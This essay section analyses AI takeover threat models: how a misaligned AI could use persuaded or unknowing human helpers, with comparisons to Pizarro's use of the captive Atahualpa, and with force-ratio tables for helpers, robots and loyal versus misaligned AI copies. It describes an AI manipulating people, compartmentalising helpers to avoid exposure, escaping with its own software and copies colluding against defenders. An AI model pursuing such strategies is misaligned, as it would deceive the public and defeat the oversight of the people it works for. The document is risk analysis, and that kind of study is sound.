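An AI could try to talk people into helping instead of paying them. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate a topic online for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and political leaning. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds of the participant moving towards its view were 81 per cent higher than when the opponent was a person without them.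 If a participant had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards that person's view, the chance with GPT-4 would be 64 per cent. Without the details, GPT-4 did about as well as a person.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger series of experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. The version optimised most heavily for persuasion moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. In one experiment, somewhat more than a third of the original effect remained after a month. The most persuasive versions also made more false claims, which the people they convinced could later discover.

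An AI that needs something done needs people to act, so changing their opinions isn't enough. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments that measured actions directly, with nearly 15,000 people. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by about 20 percentage points. But the effects on opinions didn't predict the effects on actions, so a 16-point change in opinion doesn't show how many people would act.

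Signing a petition takes a few seconds and is legal and free. If an AI had the same effect on 10,000 people, it would get about 2,000 extra signatures, but there is no reason to expect 2,000 people to host a laptop, let alone burn down a warehouse. The saboteurs and laptop hosts did take such risks, but nearly all were paid. Persuasion probably matters more for making a paid job seem innocent, or for keeping a suspicious worker going, as GPT-4's excuse did.

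### Orders from a captive emperor

Subjects of the Inca emperor Atahualpa served the Spaniards for months because they obeyed him. Francisco Pizarro seized him at Cajamarca, in northern Peru, on 16 November 1532, while an army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Kokotajlo thinks the soldiers were probably frightened by the unfamiliar weapons and afraid of getting the emperor killed. Atahualpa kept ruling from captivity. He offered to fill a room once with gold and twice with silver in return for his freedom, and officials across the empire collected about six tonnes of gold and nearly twelve of silver and had porters carry it to Cajamarca.

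Atahualpa's authority also protected the Spaniards. Three of them travelled safely to the capital, Cuzco, and stripped gold from its main temple. Chalcuchima, one of his best generals, had an army of his own but let Pizarro's brother escort him to Cajamarca, where he became a prisoner too. In April 1533 some 150 more Spaniards arrived, which nearly doubled Pizarro's force. In July Pizarro had Atahualpa executed anyway.

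A count of fighters would put Pizarro's side at 168 for most of this time, leaving out everyone who gathered and carried the ransom. It would also treat the Inca army as an enemy even though it wasn't attacking. As a captive, Atahualpa was more useful to Pizarro than any number of hired recruits, because his orders reached people who would never have worked for the Spaniards directly.

These subjects were only partly unknowing helpers. They knew that foreigners held the emperor and would get the gold, but they didn't know that paying wouldn't free him. Atahualpa, who also had aims of his own, ordered the killing of his half-brother and rival Huáscar, probably to stop the Spaniards from putting Huáscar on the throne. This removed another possible leader of resistance.

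An AI that shaped an institution's decisions might be harder to notice. Someone in a ministry or a company could receive an ordinary instruction, signed by the usual person, and have no way of knowing that an AI had steered the decision. The person who signed it might not know either, if the AI had steered them by choosing which facts and options to present. Modern officials can at least ask for reasons, go to court or refuse an illegal order, which an Inca porter could not do. But these protections are little help against decisions that look reasonable, such as buying a particular system or moving money from one budget to another.

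Control through a leader can also fail suddenly. Cortés tried it with Moctezuma, and Tenochtitlan revolted within about seven months. After Atahualpa's death, his generals fought the Spaniards, and Pizarro had to find another emperor. His first choice died within months, and his second, Manco Inca, later besieged Cuzco.

### How far to discount them

Counting people overstates what most unknowing helpers contribute, since they give an AI only a small part of their time. If 10,000 people each do two hours of work a week for it, that is 20,000 hours, or the equivalent of 500 people working 40 hours. Hours are a better measure for routine work, though someone with rare skills or access may contribute more than their hours suggest.

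The count must also allow for people who stop helping when they find out that they are helping an AI. If an AI has N helpers, a share d of them find out in a given month, and each of those quits with probability q, then the expected number left at the end of the month is N(1 − dq). The table gives the result for 10,000 helpers if 1 per cent of them find out and if all of them do.

| Chance of quitting on discovery | Left if 1 per cent find out | Left if all find out at once |
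|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9,990 | 9,000 |
| 50 per cent | 9,950 | 5,000 |
| 90 per cent | 9,910 | 1,000 |

If each person who finds out they are helping an AI has a 90 per cent chance of quitting, the AI loses 9,000 helpers when everyone finds out together. When people find out separately, it loses only 90 in the month and can replace them.

An average can hide this difference. Suppose nobody finds out alone, but each month there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone finds out at once. With q at 90 per cent, the expected number left after a month is again 9,910, but the real number will be either 10,000 or about 1,000. The chance of this collapse is about 11 per cent over a year and about 70 per cent over ten years, so an AI that needed 9,000 helpers for a single month could accept the risk more easily than one that needed them for ten years.

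As with blackmail victims, each extra helper is another person who might expose the AI. The AI could limit the damage by keeping the jobs separate, so that a person who exposes one knows nothing about the others.

News of a scheme doesn't necessarily reach the people in it or convince them that they are involved. European governments and newspapers have warned about Russian recruitment for years, yet ICCT recorded twelve new incidents in the second half of 2025 and early 2026. Someone paid to photograph a railway can keep believing that his own client is a surveyor. People who work for an institution are more likely to change course together, because a new leader or a court can change everyone's orders at once.

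Quitting also doesn't undo finished work. A machinist who learns the truth after delivering a part can refuse the next order, but the AI already has the part, just as Pizarro already had the gold. The discount should therefore apply only to work an AI still needs. This means q matters a great deal for a plan that depends on people running power stations or defending buildings during an open conflict, but hardly at all for one made up of many short jobs that are finished before anyone understands them.

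Finally, the force ratio has to allow for unknowing helpers who are also defenders. Suppose there are 100,000 defenders, including all 10,000 helpers, and the AI has nobody else. A simple headcount counts every helper on both sides and gives a ratio of 1 to 10. If the helpers all learn the truth and 90 per cent quit, the 1,000 who stay become knowing helpers and no longer count as defenders, so the ratio falls to 1,000 against 99,000, or 1 to 99. Unlike the Texcocans who changed sides, the 9,000 who quit don't add to the defenders' total, because they were already counted in it. Their earlier work still helped the AI, but they shouldn't be expected to fight for it.

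## Whether an AI would still need human helpers

Losing its human helpers would endanger an AI only if it still needed them. In 1521, the native allies did things that the Spaniards couldn't do themselves, but some researchers expect machines to become able to do everything that people now do for an AI. Human helpers would then add nothing to the AI's side, and whether to count them would no longer matter.

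### Coups without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a version of this argument, though it is mainly about people who use AI to seize a country rather than an AI acting for itself. The argument has to start with how coups work without AI, and Filan (2025) began there when interviewing Davidson about the paper in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP.

Someone who wants to seize a state needs soldiers who obey, officials who carry out orders and workers who keep turning up, and any of them can refuse. In March 1920 a brigade of right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, as chancellor. The elected government fled. But senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money and workers across Germany went on strike, and he gave up after four days.

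Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection. A general or head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the armed forces later adopt. A few people with sole access to the most capable AI could use it for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they were strong enough to act. They wouldn't have to replace a whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units stayed out.

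If machines can fight, administer and work, whoever controls them needs no human supporters, and that controller could be a misaligned AI. A ruler who has replaced soldiers with AI also has no human force left to restrain the AI.

Replacing only some of the human helpers can make a plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan needs the cooperation of n people, and each cooperates with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.6 per cent for 100 people and 60 per cent for ten. Replacing 90 of the 100 with machines therefore makes the plan about a hundred times more likely to succeed. Each of the remaining ten can still stop it, though, so each gets as much credit for success under Shapley's method as all the machines together, if the machines count as one party.

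The argument is less complete for an AI than for a president. A president already commands an army and a budget, while an AI has neither until people put it in charge of weapons and ministries. Those who do so believing it is loyal are unknowing helpers. Even with replacement, then, an AI still needs human helpers, but they contribute earlier, and most are engineers, buyers and ministers instead of fighters. *AI 2027* describes roughly this course of events.

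Machines might also make coups harder, because human soldiers sometimes obey illegal orders and a system reliably trained to refuse them would not. This would be an obstacle to a human plotter, but much less of one to a misaligned AI, because a misaligned AI is by definition one whose training didn't produce what its builders intended.

### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence that reaches a similar end point without a plotter or a plan. People have some influence simply because institutions can't run without them. They think this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

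The main example is the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, a share that has hardly changed in over a century. Firms make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, most of that money no longer goes to workers, and firms have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits likewise has less reason to represent its citizens.

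Human helpers could become less necessary without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose to a competitor that doesn't. Copying a trained AI takes only computing power, whereas a person needs years of training. Employers face labour laws and payroll taxes when they hire people, and few equivalents when they use AI. People also stop learning jobs that machines may soon do, which makes the machines more necessary.

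Most people could remain comfortable while it happened. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. If AI makes the economy ten times larger and the wage share falls to 6 per cent, wages still come to 60. Workers as a group can buy as much as before, but they now receive very little of the economy's income instead of most of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become hard to afford.

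Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of the claim about taxes. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that already represent people may therefore outlast the state's need to tax their work. The test is only partial because Norway still needs Norwegians for most other things.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related one, points out that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. If machines took over office work but progress stalled before they could do physical work such as plumbing, people would keep a good deal of leverage. But the assumption demands less than it may seem to, because Kulveit and colleagues need only continued progress, not a sudden jump.

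A force ratio can't describe this kind of takeover, because nobody is fighting and nearly everyone is on both sides. The manager who installs an AI and the customer who prefers its prices help it unknowingly, but they are also potential defenders against it. If each side includes all 8 billion people, the ratio stays at about 1 to 1 while humans lose nearly all their influence.

### What AI still depends on people for

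In late 2026 AI still depends on people even to write software, one of the things it does best. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for one of the company's models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI has automated some parts of the work, but humans remain involved. Decrypt's article on the findings, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

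The figure doesn't show how much people did, because someone who wrote a one-line instruction and someone who rewrote half the code would both count as contributing. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both descriptions could be accurate if AI contributes a lot to work that people still direct. Either way, an AI that lost all its human colleagues would probably improve more slowly but might not stop.

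An AI without human helpers would have much more trouble with hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Money can't quickly replace their workers' skills. In 2023 TSMC delayed production at its first Arizona factory by about a year because it couldn't find enough experienced people to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. Data centres also need builders, electricians, cooling engineers and power stations, which in turn need fuel and repairs. If all these people stopped work, the computers would keep running at first, but an AI that had turned against everyone would eventually lose the machines it runs on.

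Robots could reduce an AI's need for human helpers, and manufacturers are selling many more of them than a year ago. Shipments of humanoid robots topped 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (Yu, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, 2026). The third quarter added an estimated 16,500, up 347 per cent from a year earlier, almost all of them from China (Modern Robotics & A.I., *What is a humanoid robot?*, 2026). That makes about 38,500 in nine months, or one for every 96,000 of the world's roughly 3.7 billion workers.

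Few humanoid robots are replacing human workers yet. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that most are still in laboratories and showrooms. Blake (2026), in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026*, reports that their hands regularly fail at tasks that require adjusting to an unfamiliar object, such as opening varied packaging. They also run for only two to four hours on a charge, so a robot would have to recharge one to five times during an 8-to-12-hour shift. Blake's article is a short trade piece, but these limits would matter to an AI trying to use such robots to repair a power station.

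If makers ship 55,000 this year, annual shipments would have to grow about 6,700-fold to reach one robot for every ten workers. That would take between six and seven years if shipments quadrupled every year, and about thirteen if they doubled. Fourfold growth is hard to sustain because it requires new factories and more motors and metals. But capable AI might speed up the design of both robots and factories, and not every job needs a humanoid. Factories already use more than four million industrial robots of other kinds, though most stay in one place and repeat a narrow task.

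Armies have used machines more to keep people out of danger than to replace them. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, using only drones and ground robots. People steered the machines from a distance, and others had transported, armed and repaired them. Some drones can complete the last few seconds of an attack by themselves after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, but people still launch them and hold the ground, so an AI that controlled such drones would still need human helpers.

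### A ratio that changes with time

An AI's human helpers could therefore be decisive early in a takeover and contribute almost nothing later. In the table, an AI has 9,000 human helpers and faces 1 million defenders throughout, while its number of machines grows. The table expresses the machines' work as the number of people needed to do it.

| Stage | Machines, in human equivalents | Force ratio with helpers | Force ratio without helpers |
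|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Middle | 50,000 | about 1 to 17 | 1 to 20 |
| Late | 1,000,000 | about 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Counting the helpers improves the AI's ratio tenfold at first and by less than 1 per cent at the end, a change that no single ratio can show. A reader who saw only the last row might conclude that people hardly mattered, even if those 9,000 helpers had built the first machines and the AI could never have started without them. The first row alone might lead a reader to conclude that the AI must keep its helpers happy, although it may need to do so for only a few years.

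The table also assumes that machines and people can do each other's work. If one step still needs people, the late ratio is much too favourable to the AI. If a million robots depend on bearings from a single plant, for example, the 200 people who run it could stop them all. The helpers lose their power over the AI only when it can replace the last of these people, and neither side may know when that has happened.

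The Spaniards' need for native allies declined too, but much more slowly. By the spring of 1521 Cortés no longer depended on Tlaxcala alone. Yet twenty years later the viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, took tens of thousands of native warriors with him to suppress a rebellion in north-western Mexico, now known as the Mixtón War. In 1591 some 400 Tlaxcalan families moved to the northern frontier to help settle it for Spain.

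The Spaniards came to need fewer native warriors, but they still needed native workers to grow the food, build the churches and mine the silver. From the 1570s the provinces around Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, had to send about 13,500 men a year to its mines and mills, under a system that lasted until 1812. The Crown had a practical reason to keep its subjects alive, because it relied on their tribute and labor. An AI with enough capable robots would have no such reason. The comparison with Mexico therefore doesn't hold after the victory, when the AI's former helpers could be in a far worse position than Spain's.

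Potosí also illustrates that being needed protects a population from deliberate extermination much better than it protects its members from misery. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past societies depended on people, which left people some influence and made a society eventually collapse if it didn't meet their basic needs. But Spanish rule in Peru depended on forced native labour for well over two centuries, so an eventual collapse would have come too late to help most of the miners.

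### AI systems on the defenders' side

If people who work for a misaligned AI count on its side, AI systems that work for people must count on the defenders' side as long as they stay loyal. In Kokotajlo's imagined war, only one side has AI advisers. If both sides have them, the capability advantage depends on how much better one side's advisers are than the other's, and it could be small even if both sides' advisers are far better than any human strategist.

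The table uses Karnofsky's lower figure of 200 million AI copies to show how much this matters. It compares the strength of the misaligned copies with the combined strength of 8 billion people and any copies that remain loyal. It calculates strength as numbers times effectiveness, as in the linear law, and leaves out human helpers.

| Effectiveness of each copy | All copies misaligned | Half misaligned | A tenth misaligned |
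|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 1 to 40 | 1 to 81 | 1 to 409 |
| 10 times a person | 1 to 4 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 49 |
| 100 times a person | 2.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.8 | 1 to 13 |

If each copy is worth one person, the loyal copies add at most about 2 per cent to the defenders' strength, and the ratio changes mainly because the AI has fewer copies on its side. If each is worth a hundred people, the loyal copies can contribute more than all of humanity. As AI becomes more capable, the outcome depends more on which side the AI systems take and less on how many people either side can recruit.

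Unlike the number of warriors in 1521, however, the number of copies isn't fixed. Anyone who has a model's software can run as many copies as their chips allow. If an AI escaped with its own software but could use only 5 per cent of the available chips, the defenders could run 19 equally capable copies of the same model for each copy the escaped AI ran. It is therefore better to count chips than copies, and the people who supply the chips with electricity and spare parts are part of the side that holds them.

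This only helps if the defenders' copies are willing to fight another copy of the same model. Rival companies already use copies of the same model, and each copy normally works for whoever is using it. Whether that would last through a takeover depends on what kind of goal the model has. If its goal is to do what its own user wants, two copies with opposing users have opposing aims. If its goal is to bring about a particular state of the world, both copies have the same aim, and the defenders' copy has as much reason to help the attacker as the attacker's own copy does. The copies would still have to recognise each other and agree on a plan, and they might have been given different information, but they would start with much more in common than Tlaxcala and Texcoco did.

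Copies are likely to change sides together, like unknowing helpers who all find out at once. Suppose each copy is worth a hundred people, and the defenders expect a tenth of their 200 million copies to turn against them. If each copy has a separate 10 per cent chance of turning, about 20 million will turn, and the defenders will still have a 13 to 1 advantage in effective strength. If all the copies react the same way, there is a 90 per cent chance that none turns and a 10 per cent chance that all do, which would leave the defenders outnumbered 2.5 to 1 in effective strength.

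The East India Company survived the rebellion of 1857 partly because it had recruited its three armies separately, and only one of them mutinied on a large scale. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that governments buy AI systems for critical uses from several independent suppliers. This should help, but perhaps less than it helped the Company, because developers train their models with similar methods on much of the same text.

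The more defenders rely on AI, the more vulnerable they are if it turns on them. Suppose an army has 100,000 soldiers and AI systems equivalent to another 100,000. If the AI defects, the soldiers face an opponent of equal strength. If the army cuts its soldiers to 20,000 and expands its AI to the equivalent of 400,000, its total strength more than doubles, but a defection would leave the soldiers facing an opponent 20 times as strong.
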